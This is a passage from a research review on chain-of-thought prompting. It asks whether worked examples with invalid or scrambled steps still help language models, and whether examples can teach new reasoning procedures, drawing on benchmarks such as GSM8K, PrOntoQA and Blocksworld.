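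| GSM8K accuracy | Answers only | Correct steps | Invalid steps | Shuffled steps | Irrelevant steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 15.4% | 48.5% | 39.5% | 23.1% | 11.0% |
| text-davinci-003 | 15.2% | 54.5% | 51.5% | 31.0% | 16.2% |
| PaLM | 15.0% | 37.0% | 31.8% | 24.1% | 16.4% |
| Flan-PaLM | 21.8% | 63.8% | 64.4% | 64.2% | 64.5% |

With invalid steps, text-davinci-002 kept 73% of the gain from worked steps, its successor kept 92%, PaLM (which had only been pretrained) kept 76%, and Flan-PaLM kept all of it. The paper's figure of "80-90%" compares the scores directly, without subtracting the models' scores with no steps. On Bamboogle, a set of questions that need two facts, 63% to 91% of the gain remained.

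With invalid examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 did not copy the invalid reasoning. Its correct answers almost always came from sound steps. Wang, Min and colleagues therefore think that the model had already learned to reason this way in pretraining, and that the examples mainly showed it what sort of text to produce.

Critics replied that such results came from a few fairly easy tasks. In response, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, tested OpenAI's Codex on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks that earlier models found difficult. Two of the tasks are close to deduction, Web of Lies and simplifying true-or-false expressions. With three examples per task, Codex's average score was highest when the examples had correct steps, slightly lower when the steps were invalid, and lowest when the examples gave only answers. The researchers also found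 mistakes in at least three of the published prompts for these tasks. One prompt changed −41 to −61 halfway through a multiplication and still arrived at the correct product.

Their invalid examples were partly correct, however. In the one they print for true-or-false expressions, the solution starts with "Let's think step by step" and a correct statement of the order in which to apply "not", "and" and "or". The invalid part, a claim that English does not permit multiple negatives, comes after that. A model could learn a good deal about the task from the correct part.

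### The gain over a plain instruction

All these experiments measure the gain over examples with answers only (Dk), but a plain instruction to reason can also produce much of that gain. It would be more useful to measure how much of the gain over the instruction, Ck − C0, remains when the steps are wrong or scrambled.

Wang, Min and colleagues did not report C0, but Kojima and colleagues measured it at 40.7% for the same model, text-davinci-002, on the same benchmark. This allows a rough decomposition of the 9.0 points that the model lost when the steps became invalid:

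Ck − Cs = (Ck − C0) + (C0 − Cs) = (48.5 − 40.7) + (40.7 − 39.5) = 7.8 + 1.2

Invalid examples worked about as well as the sentence "Let's think step by step". Almost all the gain that worked examples gave beyond that sentence disappeared when their reasoning was invalid. The two teams used slightly different prompts, and Wang, Min and colleagues tested only 800 of the 1,319 questions, so the second decimal isn't meaningful and even the difference of 1.2 could be zero. Still, valid steps mattered little for the total gain from chain of thought but may have mattered a great deal for the part that only worked examples can supply, which is nearly the opposite of the conclusion people usually draw from the experiment.

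The 9-point loss was also not due to chance. Of the 196 questions that text-davinci-002 got right under only one of the two prompts, it got 134 right with the correct examples and 62 with the invalid ones. If the prompts were equally good, a split that uneven would occur less than once in a million tries. Wang, Min and colleagues nevertheless wrote that a systematic difference was unlikely, citing the 62 questions and the similar kinds of error under both prompts.

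text-davinci-003 lost only 3 points, and Flan-PaLM lost none. So validity seems to have mattered less as models improved, at least in grade-school mathematics. Cheng and colleagues' tests on newer models fit this trend, since masking or scrambling the examples barely changed mathematics scores.

### What had to stay intact

Irrelevant steps lowered scores the most. With steps about the wrong people and the wrong numbers, text-davinci-002 scored lower than it did with no steps. Wang, Min and colleagues read 20 of its outputs, and in 15 the model wrote about things that were not in the question, often cats and dogs or buses and passengers. It had copied the pattern of ignoring the question. The Max version of the Rex example would show the same pattern.

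Shuffling the steps also removed most of the gain, leaving only 23% for text-davinci-002 and about 40% for text-davinci-003 and PaLM. It scrambled the text more than reversing the Rex proof did, because it moved numbers and phrases separately, producing sentences such as "After eating 32 + 42 = 74, they had 32 pieces left". Shuffling only the numbers did much less harm (35.8%) than shuffling only the phrases (25.8%).

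Order probably matters because the model imitates it. If the examples put conclusions before their premises, the model will tend to do the same, and then it has to state "Rex is not heavy" before deriving that Rex is a pell. Order matters much less when a model only has to read a finished solution. When *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled the lines of complete reasoning on competition mathematics, models extracted the answer almost as well as from the original.

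Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh tested altered versions of the worked examples for GSM8K. Replacing the numbers with Greek letters hardly changed accuracy (25.7%, against 27.4% with normal steps). Changing the people and objects in the steps, so that a question about Shawn's toys had a solution about Teddy's cookies, cut accuracy to 16.6%. Steps with only equations gave 10.0%, no better than answers alone.

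Each solution has to be relevant to its own question, but the examples can come from a different task. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave base models examples about sports or coin flips and then asked GSM8K questions. The models still did arithmetic, and some of these prompts worked nearly as well as GSM8K examples and clearly better than a plain instruction to reason.

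Training on worked solutions shows a similar pattern, again mostly in mathematics. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports that corrupting the content of individual steps in the training solutions reduced accuracy only slightly, while deleting steps, shuffling them, or inserting steps from other solutions reduced it far more. Models trained on solutions with inserted steps wrote longer answers full of reasoning words, but were no more accurate than before training, and sometimes less.

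### When wrong steps did real damage

Ye, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning*, reached a different conclusion from Wang, Min and colleagues around the same time. Ye and Iyer's group replaced intermediate values in the worked examples with wrong ones and carried the error through to the final answer. In one example, Leah and her sister ended up with 27 chocolates.

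| | GSM8K, answers only | GSM8K, correct steps | GSM8K, wrong steps | Coin flips, answers only | Coin flips, correct steps | Coin flips, wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT (175 billion) | 5.5% | 32.5% | 18.5% | 51.5% | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| GPT-3 | 7.5% | 26.0% | 17.0% | 83.0% | 89.5% | 86.0% |
| text-davinci-001 | 11.0% | 25.0% | 10.0% | 68.0% | 100% | 52.0% |
| text-davinci-002 | 26.5% | 57.5% | 16.5% | 99.0% | 100% | 100% |

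OPT and GPT-3, which had only been pretrained, kept about half of their GSM8K gain. Text-davinci-002 did worse with wrong steps than with none, though it had kept 73% of its gain in the other experiment. The most obvious difference between the two studies is the wrong final answers. On coin flips, which need a little deduction, OPT kept only a fifth of its gain. The errors had little effect on text-davinci-002 there, but it could do the task without any steps.

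Ye, Iyer and colleagues conclude that models follow the reasoning in the examples to some extent, though even flawed reasoning often works better than none. Comparing their results with those of Wang, Min and colleagues suggests that models are more sensitive to an error that carries through to the answer than to one that doesn't.

The number of spoiled examples matters too. Yang, Yang and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models, spoiling either the steps or the answers and keeping the other correct. With four or five examples, this made almost no difference, as in the earlier work. With 40 examples, wrong steps cut accuracy on GSM8K and on date questions roughly in half, even though every example ended in the correct answer. The wrong steps on GSM8K consistently swapped plus for minus and multiplication for division. The models may have picked up this pattern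 or simply become confused. Either would lower accuracy, so we can't tell from the scores which happened.

On coin flips, by contrast, wrong steps with correct answers did little harm, even in large numbers. Wrong answers caused the steepest decline of all, because the models learned to reverse "yes" and "no". On a logic test, a model might also learn from the labels and pay little attention to the proofs.

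### Familiar and unfamiliar rules

The most serious objection to drawing conclusions from spoiled examples is that a model may ignore a bad example because it already knows the rule. Flan-PaLM is the clearest case. Google had trained it on worked solutions to arithmetic and factual questions, and none of the seven kinds of spoiling noticeably changed its GSM8K score. This shows that Flan-PaLM didn't need the examples, but not what a model without such training would learn from them.

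Corrupting the worked steps hurts most where the rule is unfamiliar, as expected. In *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024), Zhou, Tao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 three worked examples and inserted extra steps between the correct ones. Some of the extra steps were true but irrelevant, such as that the Earth has five oceans, and others were wrong. The questions and final answers stayed correct.

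| GPT-3.5 | Correct steps | Irrelevant steps added | Wrong steps added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition in base 9 | 46.4% | 32.1% | 13.1% |
| Addition in base 11 | 23.9% | 14.5% | 8.1% |
| Turning commands into action codes | 32.7% | 25.4% | 26.0% |
| Family relations | 45.7% | 42.7% | 32.8% |

Accuracy on base-9 addition fell by almost three quarters. People rarely write sums in base 9, so the model had to rely more on the examples, and an example that slips back into base 10 is bad guidance. Deducing family relations (a son's sister is a daughter, for example) is closer to this report's subject. Accuracy on that task fell by 13 points on average and by 17 with the most errors. Even then, the prompt contained the correct steps, so these examples were much less corrupted than those of Wang, Min and colleagues.

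Modus ponens with invented words is less familiar to a language model than ordinary arithmetic but more familiar than arithmetic in base 9. The model's training text will have included the rule many times, but not the invented words, and not necessarily the problem of choosing between two applicable rules.

### The missing test on deduction

Final answers can also hide differences in proof quality. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes a ProofWriter problem on which GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o both gave the correct label, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's solution used unsupported facts at two steps and contradicted the premises at a third. On a two-label test, flawed examples could ruin many proofs but change only half as many labels from right to wrong, because a model that guesses is right half the time.

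Wang, Min and colleagues partly answered this objection by also checking the intermediate results in each solution. On GSM8K, text-davinci-002 found 39.8% of the necessary intermediate numbers with invalid examples and 43.9% with correct ones. A matching number is weaker evidence of sound reasoning than a valid step, but they also read 20 outputs per prompt and found that the wording around each correct number was correct.

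Small tests can also hide a difference between two prompts. On Bamboogle's 125 questions, text-davinci-002 got 14 right only with correct steps and 6 right only with invalid ones. If validity made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time, so the result doesn't settle whether validity matters.

Very little of this work tested deduction. Wang, Min and colleagues chose arithmetic and factual questions partly because their changes made no sense on tasks like the coin flip, where every step has the same wording. They also had to write the invalid steps by hand. PrOntoQA would avoid both problems, because each hop depends on the one before and the program that writes the proofs could just as easily produce invalid or shuffled ones. Researchers could then measure, as Zhou and colleagues did, the share of outputs in which every step is valid, relevant and atomic.

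Nobody seems to have published that experiment, on current models or older ones. It would need a comparison prompt with only an instruction to reason, to show whether wrong or scrambled steps are worse than no examples or merely fail to help. It would also need models with room to improve, such as Qwen2.5-14B, which gained 18 points from worked proofs on hard ProverQA problems. The newest models gained nothing from worked proofs, so they would be poor candidates.

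### Procedure learning and the surviving gain

Any gain from worked examples with invalid steps can't come from learning valid steps from them. On grade-school mathematics, such examples produce most of the gain that valid ones do over examples with only answers. This is good evidence that chain-of-thought examples worked largely by eliciting abilities the models tested already had.

But an example with bad inferences still shows part of a procedure. The first spoiled Rex solution starts from a fact about Rex, brings in one premise at a time, carries each conclusion forward and stops at the property in the question. For a model that can apply modus ponens but loses its place in a proof, that might be the useful part of the example. The fact that the gain survives is therefore evidence against the idea that models learn rules of inference from examples, but it is much weaker evidence on whether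 they learn how to organize a proof.

The part of the gain that disappears is also ambiguous. The model may have lost a method it was learning, or a well-formed proof may lead the model to work more carefully than a muddled one does. A bad example can also lower accuracy itself. Attributing the loss to procedure learning would require showing that the model couldn't do the task under any other prompt, and none of the experiments with wrong or scrambled steps showed this.

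### Better steps instead of worse ones

Some researchers have used mistakes to improve examples. *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2023) puts valid and invalid reasoning side by side to show the model what to avoid. For the Rex problem, one could show the correct proof next to one that goes off course at "Rex is blue", the kind of error Saparov and He saw most often. In *No Need for Explanations* (2025), examples that paired a wrong answer with the right one, without explaining the mistake, beat ordinary chain-of-thought examples on hard mathematics. On a true-or-false problem, the wrong label alone adds no information to the right one, so a deduction example would have to show the wrong proof.

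Another approach removes unnecessary steps. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, start from a solution that reaches the correct answer and test each step in turn. They take out the step and everything after it, have a model continue in a different way k times, and have another model judge each continuation, with V = 1 if it holds up and 0 if not. The step's score is

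1 − (V₁ + … + Vₖ) / k

If nine of ten continuations succeed without a step, the step scores 0.1 and is dropped. "Rex is blue" would presumably be dropped right away. A strong model might also succeed without "Rex is a lim" by jumping straight to "Rex is a pell", so the method could turn a careful proof into one that skips steps.

On GSM8K, the pruning shortened Qwen2.5-72B's solutions from 8.1 steps to 2.0 on average, while accuracy rose from 90.0% to 97.0%. The procedure uses the known answers, so the 97.0% is the accuracy of the prepared solutions, not of a model answering new questions. Yu, Wang and colleagues mainly report that using the pruned solutions as worked examples shortened outputs without reducing accuracy. Shorter examples may also be easier to follow, since Qiu and colleagues found that irrelevant facts made even correct proofs less useful.

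Yang, Yang and colleagues replaced short human-written solutions with long ones from reasoning models. The accuracy of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K rose from 77.0% to 82.5% with solutions from a small reasoning model, but fell to 62.0% with even longer ones from QwQ-32B. Its accuracy at joining the last letters of four words rose from 41.7% to between 76% and 88%. Cheng and colleagues found little benefit from stronger models' solutions, but their baseline was a prompt with no examples, which is harder to beat than one with short examples.

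Examples can also complement one another. Ye, Iyer and colleagues gave models some examples that used only addition and others that used only multiplication, then asked questions that needed both. Mixing the two kinds worked better than using either alone, so the models evidently combined information from different examples. The researchers then tried choosing examples that were similar to the question but different from one another. With text-davinci-002, this beat random examples by 4.0 points on GSM8K and by 8.5 on e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. A logic prompt built this way might include one proof with a long chain, one with a negation and one that ends in "unknown", instead of three that differ only in their nouns.

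## Whether examples can teach a procedure the model lacks

On grade-school mathematics, worked examples with invalid steps gave most of the improvement that valid ones did, so the models probably knew the method already. To find out whether examples can also teach a new method, researchers have to test a model on something it can't yet do. Most of the tests that come close to this use planning puzzles, word games or mathematics, and only a few use deduction.

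### What would count as teaching

Suppose a prompt contains several worked problems, each requiring three deductive steps, and the model then solves new three-step problems. It may have already known how, or it may be imitating a pattern that is exactly three steps long. Testing the model on eight-step problems would reveal more, because a model that has learned to apply one rule after another should be able to continue past three steps.

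We shouldn't expect the same score at both lengths, though. If the model completes a share a of the n-hop proofs, and its mistakes are independent slips, it should complete about

a^(m/n)

of the m-hop proofs. A model that completes 86% of three-hop proofs should then complete about 67% of eight-hop ones. A score near that figure suggests that the model has the procedure and sometimes slips. A score near zero suggests that it picked up something tied to the length of the examples.

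We can conclude that the examples taught the model a procedure only if it also failed without them, even when simply told to reason and given several attempts. Otherwise, the examples may only have elicited an ability it already had, as an unusual decoding method did for pretrained models. Its reasoning steps must be valid too, because it can guess the correct label.

Even an eight-hop success would be weak evidence of teaching, because every model has read countless uses of modus ponens. An invented rule would be a stricter test:

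> Ada is a blue fim. Fims snerp daxes. Ada is blue, so Ada is not a dax.
>
> Ben is a red fim. Fims snerp daxes. Ben is not blue, so Ben is a dax.

The question might then be whether Rex, a red zorb, is a pell, given that zorbs snerp lims and lims snerp pells. A model that answers yes by correct reasoning has inferred what "snerp" means and applied the rule twice in a row, which neither example shows. It might still have built the rule from familiar parts, since "every fim is a dax unless it is blue" is an ordinary rule with an exception, so there is no sharp line between learning a procedure and recombining old ones.

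### Examples that show a search

The most direct attempt to teach a deductive procedure is in an appendix by Saparov and He. Their main experiments had shown that text-davinci-002 usually failed by taking a wrong turn but sometimes recovered. They wondered whether examples could teach it to recover more often. Their ordinary examples contained only the shortest correct proof, so none showed a recovery from a mistake.

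For the new examples they used depth-first search, a method that follows one path until it runs out, returns to the last fork and tries another. A solution to the Rex problem in this spirit could read:

> Rex is a zorb, and every zorb is a lim, so Rex is a lim. Every lim is blue, so Rex is blue. Nothing follows from that. Rex is a lim, and every lim is a pell, so Rex is a pell. No pell is heavy, so Rex is not heavy. The answer is False.

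With examples that showed a search, text-davinci-002 wrote valid proofs for 55% of 100 five-hop problems, compared with 54.5% with ordinary examples. The scoring did not penalize detours, so a model that had learned to search could have scored higher. With only 100 problems, the difference is uncertain by about 11 points either way, so the result rules out a large improvement but not a modest one.

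Saparov and He report only accuracy, so we don't know if the model searched badly or ignored that part of the examples. Searching may also be hard to copy. When the model went wrong on the problem about Alex, it went past the category it needed and continued to the end of the chain. To recover, it would have had to detect the dead end and keep track of which branch it hadn't tried.

Later developers mostly got this behavior through training. The *SynLogic* models, for example, wrote "recheck" more often as reinforcement learning went on. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes a framework that trains models to search and correct themselves, using data that include 9,132 generated planning tasks. No one seems to have published a repeat test of Saparov and He's prompt on a current model that hasn't had such training.

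### Short stacks and tall stacks

Those planning tasks come from Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a player rearranges lettered blocks into a given stack. The player can hold only one block at a time and can pick up a block only if nothing sits on it. Blocksworld is not deduction, but each action depends on what earlier actions achieved, much as each hop in a deduction depends on the one before. As with deduction problems, a program can check every step, and researchers can make the problems as long as they like.

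Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) used the puzzle in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* to test whether worked examples teach an algorithm. Their examples showed stacks of two or three blocks, and their test problems went up to 20. They also varied how general the demonstrated method was. The most general examples listed the state before each action, the reason the action was allowed and the state after it, a method that works for any planning problem. Less general examples showed a Blocksworld algorithm that takes every stack apart and rebuilds the blocks in the right order. The narrowest prompt in the comparison below covered only problems in which all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single stack.

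They tested all these prompts on 261 problems of that last, easy kind, where the solver only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the order given in the goal.

| Correct plans, all blocks starting on the table | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| No examples, "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Similar examples, plans only | 8.8% | 18.0% | 15.7% |
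| Worked examples, any planning problem | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Worked examples, any Blocksworld problem | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Worked examples, table to single stack | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

The narrowest worked examples raised GPT-4's score by 54 points over the plain instruction. Examples that gave only the plans raised it by about 4, so the gain did not come from format. This is some of the best evidence that worked examples can give a model a procedure it otherwise didn't use.

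Accuracy fell steeply with every prompt once the goal stack was taller than the stacks in the examples. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models matched patterns and did not learn an algorithm. They also argue that only the most specific prompt came close to the full improvement, but their figures don't support this. The prompt with an algorithm for any Blocksworld problem gave GPT-4 most of the same gain, and it helped Claude 3 Opus more than the most specific prompt did. Its examples started from arbitrary arrangements, so the models had to see that the first half of the method, taking stacks apart, was unnecessary for these problems.

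Accuracy would also fall as problems get larger if a model followed a sound method but made occasional errors. Building a stack of n blocks from the table takes 2(n − 1) actions, which is 4 for three blocks and 38 for twenty. With a 1% chance of error per action, a model would solve 96% of the three-block problems and 68% of the twenty-block ones. If the problems were spread evenly over the sizes, an error rate of about 2.6% per action would give GPT-4's overall score.

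Stechly and colleagues answer this objection with a separate arithmetic test, in which models simplified long expressions whose intermediate results were all single digits. Only 118 such one-step sums exist, and GPT-4-Turbo and four other models got all of them right. GPT-4-Turbo still failed on long expressions, so they argue that small errors adding up can't explain the failures. This isn't conclusive, because each step also requires finding the right pair of brackets and copying everything else correctly, and a model could make mistakes there without getting a sum wrong.

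Results differed on two other tasks. On coin flips, GPT-4-Turbo was perfect up to four flips and did not fall below 90% until 31, which implies an error rate of roughly 0.3% per flip. The model did generalize to longer problems, but the examples contributed little, since it averaged 95.7% with the plain instruction and 98.9% with examples. A task with a made-up rule gives clearer evidence. The model had to take letter 1 from word 1, letter 2 from word 2 and so on, so that "Craig Alice" gives "Cl". Worked examples raised accuracy from 1.8% to 26.0%. Stechly and colleagues did not test the plain instruction on this task, so some of the gain may come just from writing out steps.

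### Newer models on the same puzzle

The limits on stack height disappeared in the next generation of models. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro, a reasoning model from Google, the rules of Blocksworld and one solved example. The model found the shortest possible plans for problems in which more than 100 blocks had to end up in a particular place. For example, if each of 100 such blocks has three others on top of it, clearing them takes 2 × 3 × 100 = 600 actions and building the new stack takes 2 × 99 = 198, for a total of 798.

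Bohnet and colleagues also rewrote the puzzle as an abstract problem about graphs, with no mention of blocks or tables, so the model couldn't rely on having read about Blocksworld. It still solved large problems, though it began to fail at around 90 goal blocks and failed consistently after 150. They write that successful plans always matched the theoretical optimum, which is inconsistent with their report that the model solved about 58% of the problems in this series and only 21% optimally.

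Other results are mixed. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 Blocksworld problems in a set chosen to be hard, while the conventional planner Fast Downward solved 13 within the time limit. But in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell to 20% accuracy or less at 30 blocks when they wrote plans themselves. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at 100% up to 100 blocks when it only had to describe the problem formally for a planner. The Flash models are smaller than Gemini 3 Pro, and Bohnet and colleagues' main problems are easier than their size suggests because they split into independent parts.

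None of this shows that worked examples can teach a model to plan. The example in Bohnet and colleagues' prompt contained a problem and its plan, with no reasoning. A similar prompt in *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) gives a four-block problem followed by a bare list of moves, beginning with "unstack b3 b1". Such a list can show the notation and remind a model of the rules, but it can hardly teach it how to plan 800 moves. Gemini 3 Pro must have acquired that ability in training, and it wrote a long chain of thought before each plan. Bohnet and colleagues did not try the prompt without its example, so we can't say what the example contributed.

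### Combining skills from separate examples

A procedure is more useful if the model can combine it with others. A logic prompt might demonstrate modus ponens in one example and proof by cases in another, then end with a question that needs both. The nearest study is *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, which tested 12 open models on word games with invented symbols. An asterisk means "replace each word with its opposite" and a hash sign means "swap the two words", so "* Rich Humble #" should become "Proud Poor". The models could already produce opposites, but they had to learn the symbols' meanings from the examples.

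The prompts mixed examples of each simple skill with a few of the combined task. More combined examples helped, but more examples of the simple skills usually lowered accuracy. Llama-13B's accuracy fell by 7.5% on average as the number of examples per simple skill rose from 2 to 30. The models often performed only one of the two operations, and did so more often when the prompt had more examples of it. They seemed to be choosing an example to imitate instead of combining the two skills.

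Showing the intermediate step did not solve this. Given "* Grow Respect #", one model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect #" but then applied both operations again instead of just swapping those words, producing "Respect Grow". The researchers next labeled every line "Step1", "Step2" or "Step3", including in the simple examples, where question marks stood for the missing step. The scores below come from prompts with 30 examples of each simple skill and two of the combined task.

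| Average accuracy on combined tasks | No steps | Steps shown | Steps shown and labeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 13 billion | 56.2% | 51.2% | 58.1% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 80.8% | 77.6% | 87.2% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 66.1% | 64.9% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 77.2% | 92.2% | 91.3% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 8 billion | 58.2% | 60.7% | 75.1% |

Unlabeled steps raised the scores of seven of the twelve models and lowered those of the other five. Eleven models scored higher with labeled steps than with unlabeled ones. The exception, Llama 3.3, was one of the most recent models and already did well with unlabeled steps, so stronger models may need less help matching an example to the right step.

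The researchers also worked out why alignment could matter so much. Suppose each of T steps uses one skill from a set of size H. An ideal learner that treats the combined task as a single unknown can keep its error below ε, with probability 1 − δ, given

(T ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. If it knows which examples belong to which step, it needs only

(ln H + ln(T/δ)) / ε₀

for each step, where any two skills disagree on more than a share ε₀ of inputs. With 100 skills, δ = 0.05 and both ε and ε₀ equal to 0.1, a two-step task takes 123 examples the first way and 83 the second. An eight-step task takes 399 and 97. The formulas describe a learner that could exist, not how any language model works, but they suggest that an example of a proof should name the rule it uses at each step.

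### A model whose schooling stopped at fifth grade

In all these tests, nobody knows exactly what was in the models' training data. Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LittleLearner* by controlling the training data themselves. They filtered a web corpus down to 88 billion tokens of material suitable for American elementary schools, up to fifth grade, and trained a 5-billion-parameter model on it. The model can explain that gravity pulls things down, but it describes Schrödinger's cat as "a cat with two faces".

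They tested it on mathematics problems sorted by school grade, first without examples and then with three worked examples for each kind of problem. The examples came in three styles.

| LittleLearner's accuracy | Up to fifth grade | Beyond fifth grade |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 34.0% | 6.0% |
| Steps in full sentences | 36.8% | 5.9% |
| Steps as bare equations | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| Answers only | 9.2% | 0.2% |

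The best examples added 2.8 points on material the model had been trained on and nothing on other material. Examples clearly affected the model's style, since it answered much more briefly after short ones, which lowered its accuracy. Li and colleagues report identical lengths for the outputs and the examples, however, so one set of figures may be a copy of the other. They also tried a short explanation of the method for each kind of problem, using concrete numbers and no vocabulary above fifth-grade level. The explanations changed neither the model's responses nor its scores.

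Li and colleagues tested whether the model had an ability that its usual answers didn't show. They sampled up to 1,024 attempts per problem, and the gains had practically stopped after about 100. The model therefore probably lacked the methods, a condition most other studies can't establish.

The experiment still has weaknesses as a test of whether examples can teach. Li and colleagues write in one place that they made examples for every curriculum standard, and in another that they made them for the 43 standards up to fifth grade. If the harder questions came with examples of easier methods, those examples contained no new method, and only the explanations tested whether a prompt can teach one. The model is also small, and they acknowledge that small models may learn less from a prompt. Reinforcement learning on harder problems did not close the gap either, so this model was hard to teach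 even by training. Finally, the problems are mathematical, and a model trained on material up to fifth grade would have seen many simple deductions.

### Borrowed examples and larger prompts

Larger models can use examples that differ considerably from the question. In *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used worked solutions from one benchmark as examples for another. Their test sets included PrOntoQA, FOLIO, ProofWriter and Logical Deduction, a set of ordering puzzles. The table shows how much Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters gained over a prompt with no examples when a program picked the examples closest in meaning to the question.

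| Source of the examples | *FOLIO* | ProofWriter | Ordering puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | +5.9 | +5.2 | +10.3 |
| *FOLIO* | – | +5.8 | +8.3 |
| ProofWriter | +7.4 | – | +12.3 |
| Ordering puzzles | +2.5 | +2.8 | – |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | +2.5 | −0.5 | +8.3 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to examples repairing the structure of the model's reasoning. In one case they print, the model left out a link in its chain without examples and restored it when given one. But mathematics examples raised the model's score on the ordering puzzles by 8.3 points, as much as examples from *FOLIO* did, though arithmetic word problems don't show how to order things. Most of that gain probably comes from elicitation or format. On ProofWriter only the logic examples helped, so they may have taught something more specific, perhaps only how to match a conclusion against a list of premises.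 The model already solved about 77% of these ProofWriter problems unaided, so it did not lack the method.

Smaller models often did worse with borrowed examples. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 lost 19.7 points on the ordering puzzles when a program chose PrOntoQA examples by shared words, but gained 2.0 when it chose them by meaning. The 27-billion-parameter model kept improving as the number of examples grew, while the 4- and 12-billion-parameter models did not improve reliably. The losses resemble the way reasoning models misapplied strategies from similar-looking mathematics problems, except that here larger models seem less prone to this.

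Much larger numbers of examples bring prompting closer to training. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) argues that learning from a prompt meets the mathematical definition of learning, even though the model does not store the examples. Under this definition, called "probably approximately correct" learning, a learner given enough examples must with high probability reach a low error on new cases. The experiments covered four models, nine families of formal tasks and up to 100 examples, with 1.89 million predictions per model. The tasks used regular languages, which a machine with a fixed number of states can check (such as strings with an even number of ones), and context-free languages, which also allow nesting, as in matched brackets. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of examples, and the differences between models shrank.

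This is good evidence that prompts can supply information the model uses. It doesn't show whether they teach a procedure in the stronger sense, because the definition only covers new cases from the same source as the examples. A model could meet it on three-hop problems and still fail every eight-hop problem. De Wynter therefore also tested cases progressively further from the examples.

### Recognizing a task and learning it

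*A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023) distinguishes recognizing a task from learning one. A model recognizes a task when the examples show it which familiar task to do, and learns a task when it picks up a new relation between questions and answers from the examples. This is close to the difference between elicitation and procedure learning.

Changing the labels can separate recognizing a task from learning it. If the examples answer logic questions at random with "True" and "False", they still show that the task is to judge statements, so any gain must come from recognition. If they instead use "@" for true and "&" for false, the model also has to learn from the prompt what the symbols mean, because nothing in its training connects them with truth. Success would show only that the model had learned two labels, not how to prove anything.

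*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that models can learn truly new tasks from examples in the prompt, but that the examples can't fully overcome relations between labels learned in pretraining. Examples closer to the question also had more influence. The coin-flip experiments by Yang, Yang and colleagues fit these findings only partly, since the models learned to swap "yes" and "no" when given 40 reversed examples. On a deduction benchmark, a model could likewise adopt a new convention for "unknown" and continue to reason as before.

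Theory doesn't settle the question either. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) argues that examples help a model retrieve tasks similar to ones it has learned, while a chain of thought lets it build a complex task out of simpler ones. It finds that chain-of-thought steps help when each subtask is easier to learn and the examples suit it. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that learning from a prompt goes beyond memorizing training text but falls short of running an independent symbolic algorithm. On both accounts, a model can do new things with a prompt, mostly by recombining what it learned in training.

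### Inside Llama 2

In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) looked at what happens inside the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as it follows worked proofs to solve PrOntoQA problems about invented categories. In one problem, tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, and the question is whether Max is bright. The researchers divided the model's solution into ten decisions, such as which premise to use next, which words to copy and what to conclude.

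Dutta and colleagues focused on attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 of them in 32 layers. To find which ones mattered, they replaced the output of selected heads with an average from other problems and checked whether the model still wrote the right next word. About 400 heads were enough to keep more than 90% of its original accuracy. The heads for choosing, copying and concluding overlapped heavily, so the model has no separate component for applying modus ponens.

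To use a premise such as "lempuses are tumpuses", the model must link the two words internally. Dutta and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell from the model's activations whether two categories were related, unrelated or related by a "not". Its accuracy peaked between the 10th and 15th layers, at about the same level with no examples in the prompt as with up to four, so this part of the deduction did not come from the examples.

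The examples did influence later parts of the process. While the model wrote a given step, it paid more attention to the matching step in the examples, as it would if it used them as a template for the order of the proof. Some attention heads also copied answer words directly from the examples, where the same invented category played a different role. Those heads could push the model towards a wrong answer, although fewer of them were active as the solution progressed. The heads that wrote the answers were all in the 16th layer or later, and they drew on the question and the model's own earlier steps as well as the examples.

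These findings fit elicitation better than procedure learning. The model could already connect the categories, and the examples seem to have organized its use of that ability. But the findings come from one small 2023 model tested on short problems. A classifier can show that information is present in the model but not that the model uses it. A simple linear classifier also failed at this task, so the more complex one may have done some of the computation itself. Removing attention heads gives stronger evidence about causes, though other heads often compensate for a missing one.

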